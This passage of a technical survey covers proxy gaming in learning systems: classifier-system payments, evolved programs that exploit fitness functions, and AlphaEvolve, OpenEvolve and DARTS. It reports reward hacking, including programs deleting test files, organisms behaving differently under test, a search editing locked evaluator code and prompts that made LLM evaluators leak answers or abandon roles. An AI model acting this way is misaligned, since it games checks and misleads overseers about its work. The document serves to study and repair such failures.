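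Rules can also collect payments without contributing anything. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that many rules in a Holland system are active at once and usually share the reward. Any rule can then profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm. Suppose four useful rules share a reward of 1,000, so each gets 250. If a fifth rule joins them and spoils one attempt in ten, the average reward falls to 900 and each of the five gets 180. Unlike H59, the fifth rule doesn't have to falsify any record to get its share.

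Classifier systems had a poor record by the 1990s. Baum and Durdanovic cite an earlier finding that these systems could rarely keep a chain of more than a few rules stable. Wilson experimented with a simplified system in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* and found that competitive bidding did not improve performance. In 1998 Hayashi and Suematsu wrote that one reason for disappointment with classifier systems was the conflict between a rule's strength and the performance of the whole set.

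### XCS and the accuracy of predictions

In 1995 Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that separates how much a rule expects to earn from how much it deserves to reproduce. Each rule predicts the payoff of its action, and XCS moves the prediction a little towards every payoff that follows:

new prediction = old prediction + β × (payoff − old prediction)

The learning rate β is a small fraction. XCS also keeps a running average of the size of each rule's errors. A rule's fitness depends on its accuracy compared with other rules that recommend the same action in the same situation, so a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of 0 can be as fit as one that correctly predicts 1,000. In the earlier example, X is the general rule's action and Y is the right action for the second situation.

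| Rule | Payoffs | Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in either situation | 1,000 or 0 | 500 | 500 |
| X in the first situation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| X in the second situation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y in the second situation | 300 | 300 | 0 |

XCS estimates an action's value by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, weighted by fitness. The general rule's prediction is always wrong by 500, so it has almost no weight. In the second situation, the estimates are about 0 for X and 300 for Y, so XCS chooses Y.

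XCS needs the rule that recommends X in the second situation, even though X earns nothing there. Without it, XCS would have only the general rule's prediction for X in that situation, so it would predict 500 and choose wrongly again. Lanzi, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Milano, describes this weakness, in which a rule with no rivals in some situation has high fitness there even if it is inaccurate.

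Kovacs (2004), in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, reports that strength-based systems adapt and generalise poorly on some fairly simple tasks, while XCS appears to do both well. He attributes the difference to over-general rules, which are fit in a strength-based version of XCS and unfit in XCS itself. He had to simplify the systems drastically to analyse them, so the analysis is qualitative.

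Kovacs also designed over-general rules that defeat XCS but not the strength-based version, by making some payoffs more variable than others. For example, an action might earn 0 or 600 at random in one situation and a steady 200 in another. A rule for the noisy situation alone predicts 300 and is always wrong by 300. A rule covering both predicts 250, and its average error is only 175. XCS would rate the second rule as more accurate, although its prediction for the noisy situation is worse. Accuracy is also a proxy, and in this case it penalises a rule for noise that no rule could predict.

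Researchers' own tests of these systems had a similar problem, because they often judged how well a system discovered rules by how accurately it classified small test problems. Kovacs and Kerber, in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, restricted the system to its initial random rules and still got high accuracy. High accuracy on such problems is therefore weak evidence that the search for new rules works.

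### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute, kept Holland's payments but changed the market in which rules paid each other. His Hayek machine is a population of small programs, or agents, that each have their own money. In each auction, every agent simulates its action and bids what it estimates the resulting state would be worth, up to the limit of its funds. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, takes control of the whole world and acts. It then collects any reward, plus the next winner's bid. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum argued that prices in such a market come to approximate the future reward from using each agent.

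Baum and Durdanovic published the bids from one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let one of them out. Leaving aside taxes and the share of profit that agents pay to their creators, the accounts look like this:

| Agent | Paid for control | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| A1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
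| A1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| A1198 | 13.741 | 13.000 (the reward) | −0.741 |
| All agents | | | 6.251 |

A1198 won the last two auctions, so its payment to itself cancels out. The other payments between agents cancel too. The agents' combined gain is the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that the first winner paid out of the market, so as a group they can gain money only from the world's reward. A1198 slightly overestimated the value of the final position and lost money here, though it was profitable on other puzzles.

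Baum's design depends on three conditions: everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and trades conserve money. Ownership stops agents from claiming a reward just because they are active. The harmful fifth rule in the earlier example would have to outbid every other agent to buy the whole world, and it could profit only by making the world worth more than it paid.

Voluntary trade protects the owner from having to sell too cheaply. An owner can keep control by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because the owner pays the bid to itself. If a low bidder could sometimes win, it might buy a position worth 900 for 100, spoil it, and sell it for 200. It would gain 100 while destroying 700 in value.

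Conservation of money stops agents from living on income that doesn't ultimately come from outside rewards. An agent must provide the starting capital for any mutated copy it makes of itself, so a family of bad agents uses up its own funds. If newcomers arrived with free money, older agents could survive by selling them worthless positions. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that when these conditions hold and agents accept only profitable trades, a new agent can make money only by increasing the total that the world pays.

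Competition in this market can also remove the over-general rule. A specialist for the first situation could bid up to 1,000 there and take over that income. The general rule would then have only its losses in the second situation and would go broke. But this works only after the proposer has produced a specialist.

### Stacking blocks with and without the rules

In the main test, a block-stacking task, the system saw one stack of coloured blocks and had to build a copy from blocks scattered over three other stacks, then signal that it had finished. It got a reward only for a perfect copy. Baum and Durdanovic gave some versions a function that counts how many blocks are already correct.

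| System | Given the counting function? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek, best run | Yes | Solved almost 90% of 200-block problems |
| Hayek | No | Solved problems of about 50 blocks |
| Hayek with winners chosen at random, in proportion to their bids | Yes | Never solved more than 6 blocks |
| Neural network, on an easier version of the task | Yes | Learned to solve about 8 blocks |

Hayek's successful populations had a thousand or more agents. A few cleared wrong blocks off the copy, most added blocks to it, and some declared the task finished. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on a large problem, and the reward came only at the end. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the auction picked whichever agent made the most progress.

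Some classifier systems already chose winners at random in proportion to their bids, a practice Wilson advocated in 1994. In Hayek, this violated the owner's right to refuse a sale, and performance collapsed. Breaking conservation of money was just as damaging. Whenever agents could get money without solving problems, which bugs in the code allowed a few times, they learned to do so and stopped cooperating. If taxes drained money too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random agents.

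Hayek's designers ran these experiments themselves, and they describe the runs with broken conservation only in words. They also found Hayek fairly insensitive to its settings, while other researchers later found it so sensitive that its results were hard to reproduce. Still, changing only how the auction chose a winner produced the large gap between 6 blocks and 200.

Baum and Durdanovic also tried to extend the market to the proposer. They added agents that wrote or modified other agents and earned a share of their descendants' profits. To test whether these creators had learned anything, they ran a control in which the system replaced each creator's work with a random mutation. After a week, the real creators did 30% to 50% better than the control. But running them took so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler version.

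### What the market does not protect against

A sound payment scheme doesn't help if the proposer can't find the next useful agent. Hayek stalled on Rubik's cube, which Baum and Durdanovic blamed on the length of code each further step would have needed. Markets also rule out some good programs, because a chain of agents is stable only if bids tend to rise along it. Agents that sell for less than they paid go broke. The first version of Hayek could solve large block problems only with extra rewards for partial progress. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that with those rewards and some simple features, it learned to solve block problems of any size.

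Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived the idea with language-model agents that differ only in their written instructions, bids and wealth. The winner of each auction pays the previous winner, as in Hayek, and new agents replace bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without those limits. The population averaged 43.9% over several runs, so its advantage depends on picking the best run.

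The auction also mattered less than in Hayek. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without the new agents that learn from failed ones.

Their mathematical analysis shows that bankruptcy doesn't always eliminate agents that overpay. An agent working alone will run out of money if it keeps paying more than its actions are worth, but two agents can overpay each other indefinitely because the money stays between them. Such a cartel can survive, and even become a monopoly, as long as it doesn't lose money to the rest of the market. Qi and colleagues also give every new agent starting wealth and have it outbid its rivals in its first auction. This wealth doesn't come from a parent, so it adds money from outside, which is one of the ways Baum and Durdanovic broke conservation. A regular rent on all agents removes some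 of it.

No payment rule inside the market can correct a bad reward from outside. In a market of coding agents that earns money for each passing test, an agent that deleted a failing test would receive a reward. The agent that had found the test file would get a share when the next agent paid it for control. Every payment would follow the rules, and the market would produce more agents like these.

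The Rubik's cube experiments show how hard it can be to choose a better reward. In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic rewarded Hayek for the number of coloured squares in the right place. It learned to place about 20 more correctly, then stopped improving. A cube with most of its squares in place can still be many moves from a solution, and the moves that would solve it often undo earlier progress. In runs that rewarded only a completely solved cube, Hayek learned to solve 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30, but then it also stopped improving.

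## Evolved programs that satisfied the fitness function and missed the goal

In Holland's classifier systems, a genetic algorithm proposed the rules and a flow of payments judged them. Many researchers run this kind of search on its own, to breed robot bodies, lenses or computer programs. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and repeats these steps:

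1. Score each candidate with the fitness function.
2. Select parents, favouring those with high scores.
3. Make offspring by copying parents with random changes or by combining parts of two parents. (In some algorithms the rate of change evolves too.)
4. Put the offspring into the population in place of weaker candidates.

The fitness function is the loop's evaluator. Researchers usually set it before the run and leave it unchanged, so only the candidates change. That makes these cases easier to interpret than H59, which altered the records behind its own rating. When an evolved candidate scores well but is useless, the fitness function nearly always failed from the start to measure what the researcher wanted.

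For a long time researchers shared such stories by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collected 32 of them, with first-hand accounts.

### Measures that left something out

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted them to find ways of travelling across land, and he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over, which turned their potential energy into speed. Some somersaulted to keep moving longer. Sims then gave every creature time to collapse before scoring began, which removed the advantage of being tall.

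Peter Krcah had more trouble when he bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high to begin with. So he changed the measure to the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some of the next creatures were again very tall, and they scored nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature scored well without jumping, by kicking its foot off the ground and toppling head first so that the foot swung high into the air.

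Programs can pass software tests in much the same way. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and its fitness function counts the tests that each version passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another project the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none. The tests were written with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit either kind of program. According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

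### Errors in the simulator

A researcher can also choose the right measure but apply it in a faulty simulation. William Punch and a group of physicists were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball. They used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next run produced a result that violated a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

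In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on an aircraft carrier. A good solution had to put little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, and he became suspicious of the simulator. The programs were braking so violently that the number for the force grew too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a very gentle landing. This accidental discovery of a bug led to work on using evolutionary search to test software.

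### Test data that a program could delete

In one GenProg experiment, text files held the correct outputs, and a program's score depended on how closely its own output matched them. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them and found they were still broken. One had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was no file to compare with.

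This tampering affected the whole population. All candidates shared the same files, so programs that had deleted nothing also got perfect scores, and selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones. This was possible only because programs could write to the evaluator's data and a missing target counted as a perfect match. Treating a missing file as a failure would have removed the reward for deleting it, but one program that deleted it could still have ruined every program's score. To prevent that, the researchers would have had to block programs from changing or deleting the files.

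### Organisms that behaved differently in the test

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. But his organisms could also copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and he needed to keep that effect out of the results. So whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system removed it.

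Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They could evolve this behavior without understanding that they were in a test. A mutant that happened to stop copying on the test inputs survived a filter that removed rivals that copied faster during the test, and it copied itself at full speed outside the test.

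Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the normal environment, so that nothing distinguished the test. This helped, but rates still rose, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p. It gets through the test if it happens not to perform the task, which has probability 1 − p, and afterwards it gains from the task in a share p of cases. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to

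p × (1 − p)

which is zero for a mutant that always or never performs the task, and highest when p is one half. This is a simplified model, but it shows why a single random test could not keep the rates down.

Ofria's third repair worked. The system tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors. He was now directly measuring the rate he wanted to hold constant, so organisms could no longer pass by copying slowly on one occasion.

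Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The highest-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last been right. The researchers solved the problem simply by shuffling the order.

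The repairs that worked immediately removed the source of the unearned score. Sims removed the stored energy, and shuffling removed the pattern. Krcah and the carbon physicists ruled out only the trick they had seen, which left others available. Ofria's second repair fixed a real fault, the recognisable inputs, but another fault remained.

### Searching for variety instead of a high score

If the problem comes from optimizing a flawed measure too hard, one answer is to optimize it less. Novelty search drops the objective altogether and selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from earlier ones. Kenneth Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, where users breed images by choosing the ones they like. While breeding variations on an alien face, he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. A search that scored images by their resemblance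 to a car would probably have discarded the alien face.

Quality-diversity methods restore the fitness function, but use it only to compare similar candidates. In MAP-Elites, the best-known of them, the researcher chooses several features of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm keeps the fittest candidate it finds for each cell. In 2015 Antoine Cully and his colleagues used it to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The six features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground, and fitness was speed. The search ran in simulation and built a large collection of different gaits. When the real robot had a broken leg or motor, it tried gaits from the collection and, in under two minutes, found one that worked. An ordinary search for the fastest gait might have produced only a gait that needed the broken leg.

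One cell was for a robot that walked with each of its six feet touching the ground 0% of the time. The team thought this was impossible, but MAP-Elites filled the cell with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The robot met the definition because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

The elbow walk was a legitimate solution, but MAP-Elites would also have kept a simulator exploit. It keeps the fittest candidate in each cell, so candidates that exploit an error in the fitness function or the simulator can still win, perhaps with a different trick in every cell. The features that define the cells are also imperfect measurements. Novelty search has no objective to exploit, but picking out the useful results requires another evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a MAP-Elites search exploited its own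 evaluator. A judge that compared candidates with one another was more resistant to exploitation.

### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on research mailing lists and chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. They believe that a mismatch between measure and goal is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners", but this is an informed impression. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. Researchers have since measured exploit rates for coding agents.

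The collection also favours exploits that were easy to notice because scores became perfect overnight, scores rose tenfold, or the winning creature looked absurd. An exploit that raised the score by 3% and looked normal might have ended up in a published result. The stories are much better evidence on narrower points, such as how a particular exploit worked and whether a repair worked.

Dharna and colleagues' sequel collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. It mostly covers surprises from research that wasn't designed to provoke bad behaviour. That makes the cases more natural, but the collection doesn't supply the missing rates either.

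### AlphaEvolve and the verifiers it exploited

Newer systems use language models in place of random mutation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models edit programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the better programs become the basis for further edits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its successes and failures on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. In most runs, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and the object's score became the program's score.

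The team also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, wrote in *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. For example, they asked it for a polygon in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether such a polygon exists. The first verifier treated distances as equal if they matched to a high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that the distances were too close to tell apart. The team then penalized crowded corners by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. After that, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner is the same distance from three others, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with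 four.

Another problem concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. The goal is to find the lowest possible density of triangles for each density of edges. Mathematicians already know the answer, which is a curve made of arches. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined these points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, giving better scores to smaller areas. But a straight line between two points on an arch passes below the arch, through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible. The team noticed because AlphaEvolve's score was better than the true optimum.

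Their repair relied on two known facts about the curve. It never falls as the edge density rises, and its slope is never more than 3. Write C(ρ) for the lowest triangle density at edge density ρ. A graph with edge density r and triangle density t then proves that

C(ρ) ≤ t, when ρ ≤ r

C(ρ) ≤ t + 3(ρ − r), when ρ ≥ r

The new evaluator drew these two lines from every point and measured the area under all of them. This area can't be smaller than the area under the true curve, so no arrangement of points could produce an impossible score any longer. AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer.

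Any error in such a score counts against the candidate. Tao recommends this approach more generally, using exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic (which tracks a range sure to contain the true value) and assuming the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. For the problem of finding the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor, the evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. Checking the sofa only at separate moments would have let it pass through the wall between them. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible area.

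Strict evaluators can take longer to run and require expertise to design. On one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that let some errors through with a slower one that used exact fractions. They also needed expertise to spot a weakness and find a safe bound. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a 2026 study of AlphaEvolve in combinatorics, likewise leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Exploits are much easier to detect when the right answer is known in advance. An impossible score revealed the triangle exploit, but on an open problem a false record can look like a discovery.

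Evaluators that contained language models were harder to repair. In one experiment, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and they could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had access to the function. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some phrasings got it to do so anyway. The best programs were then the ones that extracted the answer fastest. The team stopped the leak by restricting the model to "yes" or "no". But the model often answered incorrectly, and the evolved programs were less reliable than the team had hoped, though they still beat programs that could not ask questions.

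In another experiment, cheap language models played the guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won the top prize every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models could not reliably follow its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The program that reached the full $110 did so by sending messages that told the guards to abandon their roles, which broke the simulation.

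### Locked code, overrides and inspectors

Groups that evolve practical software have seen similar exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a better way to divide work among the "experts", or sub-networks, of a large model. One program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Another caught the error triggered by an undefined memory limit and kept running, so the limit had no effect. The paper reports that reward hacking was much more frequent, and subtler, when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. It therefore recommends restricting what the model can change.

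That works only if the software enforces the restriction. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for rules about what a language model should discard from its working memory to stay within a budget. The evaluator accepted each program's list of items to keep without checking that it fitted the budget, and the search found a program that did nothing. In a later run, the search altered code that was supposed to be locked. Markers in the file showed which part the model could edit, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them for limited edits, and its standard instructions to the model did not mention them. The researchers discarded the final program and reported one from about 200 steps earlier. With only one such run, they could not rule out that this earlier result was luck.

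A safer method is to let the model edit everything and then overwrite the parts that matter. *Progress over Points* (2025) applies this to a search for faster ways of training a language model to a set level of error. When the evaluator runs a candidate program, it replaces the program's training data, test data, text length and error formula with its own. The best evolved program reached the target in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the previous record. The drawback is that the search can't discover a better error formula, because the evaluator overwrites any new one.

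*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on a system called Vesper, deals with exploits that get past the evaluator. A single hacked program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population and makes the rest of the search worthless. In Vesper, a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags cannot become parents, but the agent can miss some hacks, and those still produce offspring.

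## Cheap quality estimates in neural architecture search

AlphaEvolve's evaluators could often run a candidate program in full within minutes. Testing a new neural network design takes much longer, because the network first needs hours or days of training. Most methods for neural architecture search, which automates network design, therefore score designs with estimates that need much less computation. Around 2019, researchers discovered that some of these estimates ranked designs hardly better than chance. One popular method, DARTS, could keep improving its own score while selecting worse and worse designs.

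### The parts of a search and what they cost

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide a search into three components. The search space is the set of allowed designs, the search method proposes designs from it, and the evaluation method estimates how good each design is.

Most searches design only a small building block, called a cell, and a person decides how many copies to stack. A cell is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge applies an operation to the data passing along it. The operation can be a convolution, which slides a small learned filter across an image; pooling, which summarises neighbouring values; or a skip connection, which copies its input and so has no parameters to learn.

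The first searches trained every candidate in full. One search using reinforcement learning took 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and an evolutionary search took 3,150. Li and Talwalkar estimated how much computation different evaluation methods need per design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) adds an estimate that takes even less computation because it needs no training.

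| Evaluation method | Approximate cost per design |
|---|---|
| Full training | 4 hours |
| Training that stops early for weak designs | 19 minutes |
| Weights shared between designs | 48 seconds |
| Training-free score | 2 seconds |

### One large network that lends its weights

ENAS, a method from 2018, introduced weight sharing, which cut the computation needed for an architecture search from thousands of GPU-days to about one. ENAS builds one large network that contains every candidate design as a part. Two designs that use the same operation in the same place also use the same weights.

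Li and Talwalkar's simplest version works like this:

1. Pick a random design for each small batch of training data, and update only the weights that this design uses.
2. After enough batches, pick thousands of random designs and measure how accurate each one is with the shared weights, on data kept out of training.
3. Train the best-scoring design from scratch.

The shared weights are used for a huge number of designs, so they aren't ideal for any of them. If every design lost the same amount of accuracy as a result, the ranking would stay the same. But a design that loses more accuracy than the others will look worse than it is.

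### How DARTS searches

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found a way to do without separate candidates. DARTS puts all the possible operations on every edge at once and mixes their outputs. Each operation o on an edge has an adjustable number αₒ, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of o = exp(αₒ) / (sum of exp(α) over all operations on the edge)

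output of the edge = sum over all operations of (weight of o) × o(x)

Here x is the edge's input. If three operations have α values of 1, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Because the weights vary smoothly, DARTS can improve the design by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges each number in the direction that reduces the error.

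DARTS has two sets of numbers to learn. The α values describe the architecture, and w stands for the network's ordinary weights, such as the filters in its convolutions. DARTS splits the training data in half and gives each set its own objective:

choose α to minimise L_val(w*(α), α)

where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

L_train is the error on one half of the data, and L_val, the validation loss, is the error on the other. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted α and w to all the data together, the resulting design had a test error of 4.16%, worse than random search.

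Solving this exactly would mean training the network to the end after every change to α. DARTS looks only one training step ahead:

w*(α) ≈ w − ξ × (gradient of L_train with respect to w)

where ξ is the size of the step. The search then alternates between a small change to α that lowers the validation loss and a small change to w that lowers the training loss. A cheaper version sets ξ to zero and so assumes that the current weights are already the best ones.

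When the search ends, DARTS turns its mixtures into an ordinary network. For each node in an image-processing cell, it keeps the two strongest incoming operations, ranked by softmax weight, and deletes the rest. It also discards the learned network weights w, stacks 20 copies of the cell (the search used 8), and trains the new network from scratch.

On CIFAR-10, DARTS had a test error of 2.76%, compared with 3.29% for the random search in the same study. Four searches together took 4 GPU-days. The best evolutionary result was 2.55%, but it took nearly 800 times as much search compute. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the mixture DARTS optimises may differ from the network it outputs.

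### The collapse into skip connections

Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, made it possible to compare a search's result with the best architecture in the search space. They chose a small space, with six edges per cell and five possible operations per edge, and trained all 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. They then ran ten search methods on it and looked up how well each method's choice had performed when trained.

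| Method | Uses shared weights? | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Yes | 54.30% |
| ENAS | Yes | 53.89% |
| Random search with shared weights | Yes | 84.07% |
| GDAS, a relative of DARTS | Yes | 93.61% |
| Random search with brief training | No | 93.70% |
| Best cell in the space | – | 94.37% |

All three DARTS runs ended with a skip connection on every edge, so the cells computed almost nothing. The fixed parts of the network around the cells still contained convolutions, which is presumably why accuracy was as high as 54%. The more careful version of DARTS, which looks one step ahead, took longer to collapse but reached the same result. Dong and Yang warned that they had used settings chosen for DARTS's original search space, so poor tuning might have caused the collapse.

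Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, made that explanation less likely. They kept the original settings but shrank the search space, which should have made the search easier. In one version, DARTS had to choose between a convolution and a skip connection for each edge, the two operations it had picked most often before. It filled almost every edge with skip connections. In another version, the alternative to the convolution was an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in its main cell.

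They also built a space with only 81 designs and trained all of them to track the true quality of DARTS's current choice during the search. DARTS came close to the best design, but from about epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the data) its choices got worse. The large network's validation error did not rise over this period. In the terms used for self-grading loops, S kept improving or held steady while V fell.

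### Why copying beats computing

*Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) observed that researchers had compared these searches with random choice but still knew little about why they produce particular designs. The most likely reason for the skip connections is that DARTS scores each operation as part of a mixture and then uses it alone.

Suppose an edge works best when it combines three parts of its input with one part correction from a convolution. The search will move towards a weight of 0.75 for the skip connection and 0.25 for the convolution, and the validation loss will fall. The convolution can't make up for a small weight by producing larger numbers, because DARTS turns off that kind of rescaling during the search. If the final step has to choose between the two, it keeps the skip connection and deletes the convolution, which did all of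 the edge's processing. The good validation score was accurate for the mixture, but the final network doesn't contain that mixture.

Skip connections also have an early advantage because they work from the first step, while a convolution starts with random filters and is useful only after some training. Training has less effect on an operation with a small weight, so this advantage can grow. Liu and colleagues started all operations with equal weights so that each would get enough training at first, but nothing in the method keeps the weights equal after that.

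Neither reason explains the noise operation, which carries no information and has no parameters to train. DARTS's weights must therefore be unreliable measures of an operation's usefulness in other ways too.

Zela and colleagues traced part of the problem to the final step, which turns mixtures into single operations. This step moves α a long way, so it can raise the validation loss sharply if the loss curves steeply around the α that the search found, but it hardly changes the loss if the curve is flat there. They measured this curvature with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with respect to α. Across 24 designs from one of their search spaces, the correlation between curvature and final test error was 0.867. They never saw a large drop in accuracy at the final step when curvature was low.

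### Stopping early and regularising

DARTS optimises the validation loss, so it can't avoid overfitting in the usual way, by stopping when that loss stops improving. Zela and colleagues instead use the curvature to decide when to stop. They smooth it over five epochs, stop the search if it has grown by more than a third in the last five, and return the design from five epochs earlier.

They also tried stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. One method hides parts of the images, and another penalises large weights. Their recommended version, RobustDARTS, runs four searches with different amounts of regularisation, trains each resulting design briefly from scratch and keeps the best. The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors for their four small search spaces. The RobustDARTS results use the penalty on large weights.

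| Search space | DARTS | DARTS with early stopping | RobustDARTS | Random search with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pre-selected operations per edge | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% | 3.23% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% | 3.66% |
| Convolution, skip or no connection | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% | 2.95% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% | 8.07% |

Both repairs helped a lot, but on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, random search still did best in two of the four search spaces. In the full-sized original space, RobustDARTS cut the CIFAR-100 error from 20.58% to 18.01%, but it made no real difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed and tuned DARTS.

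Another experiment shows how badly the search score could mislead. Zela and colleagues searched for networks that judge depth from pairs of images, and varied how much they distorted the training images during the search.

| Strength of distortion | Error of the large network during the search | Test error of the final design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 3.83 |
| 0.5 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| 1.0 | 4.61 | 3.12 |
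| 2.0 | 7.45 | 2.33 |

The strongest distortion gave the worst score during the search and the best final design. Distortion makes the search network's task harder, so its errors aren't strictly comparable from row to row. But using those errors to choose a setting would have led to picking 0.5, with an error over 40% higher than necessary.

Curvature worked as a safeguard because the search was not trying to improve it, but it is still only a proxy. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) describes a version of DARTS that adds random noise during the search. Curvature rose sharply in this version too, yet the final designs were good, and designs from the points where the stopping rule would have halted the search did worse on average. The paper concludes that the curvature rule "rejects good models by mistake".

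### Capping the number of skip connections

A more direct fix is to limit how many skip connections a cell may contain, but Dong and Yang ask users of their benchmark not to do this. The best designs in the benchmark's search space are already known, so a researcher can choose a limit that leads the search to them, and the method may then fail on other problems.

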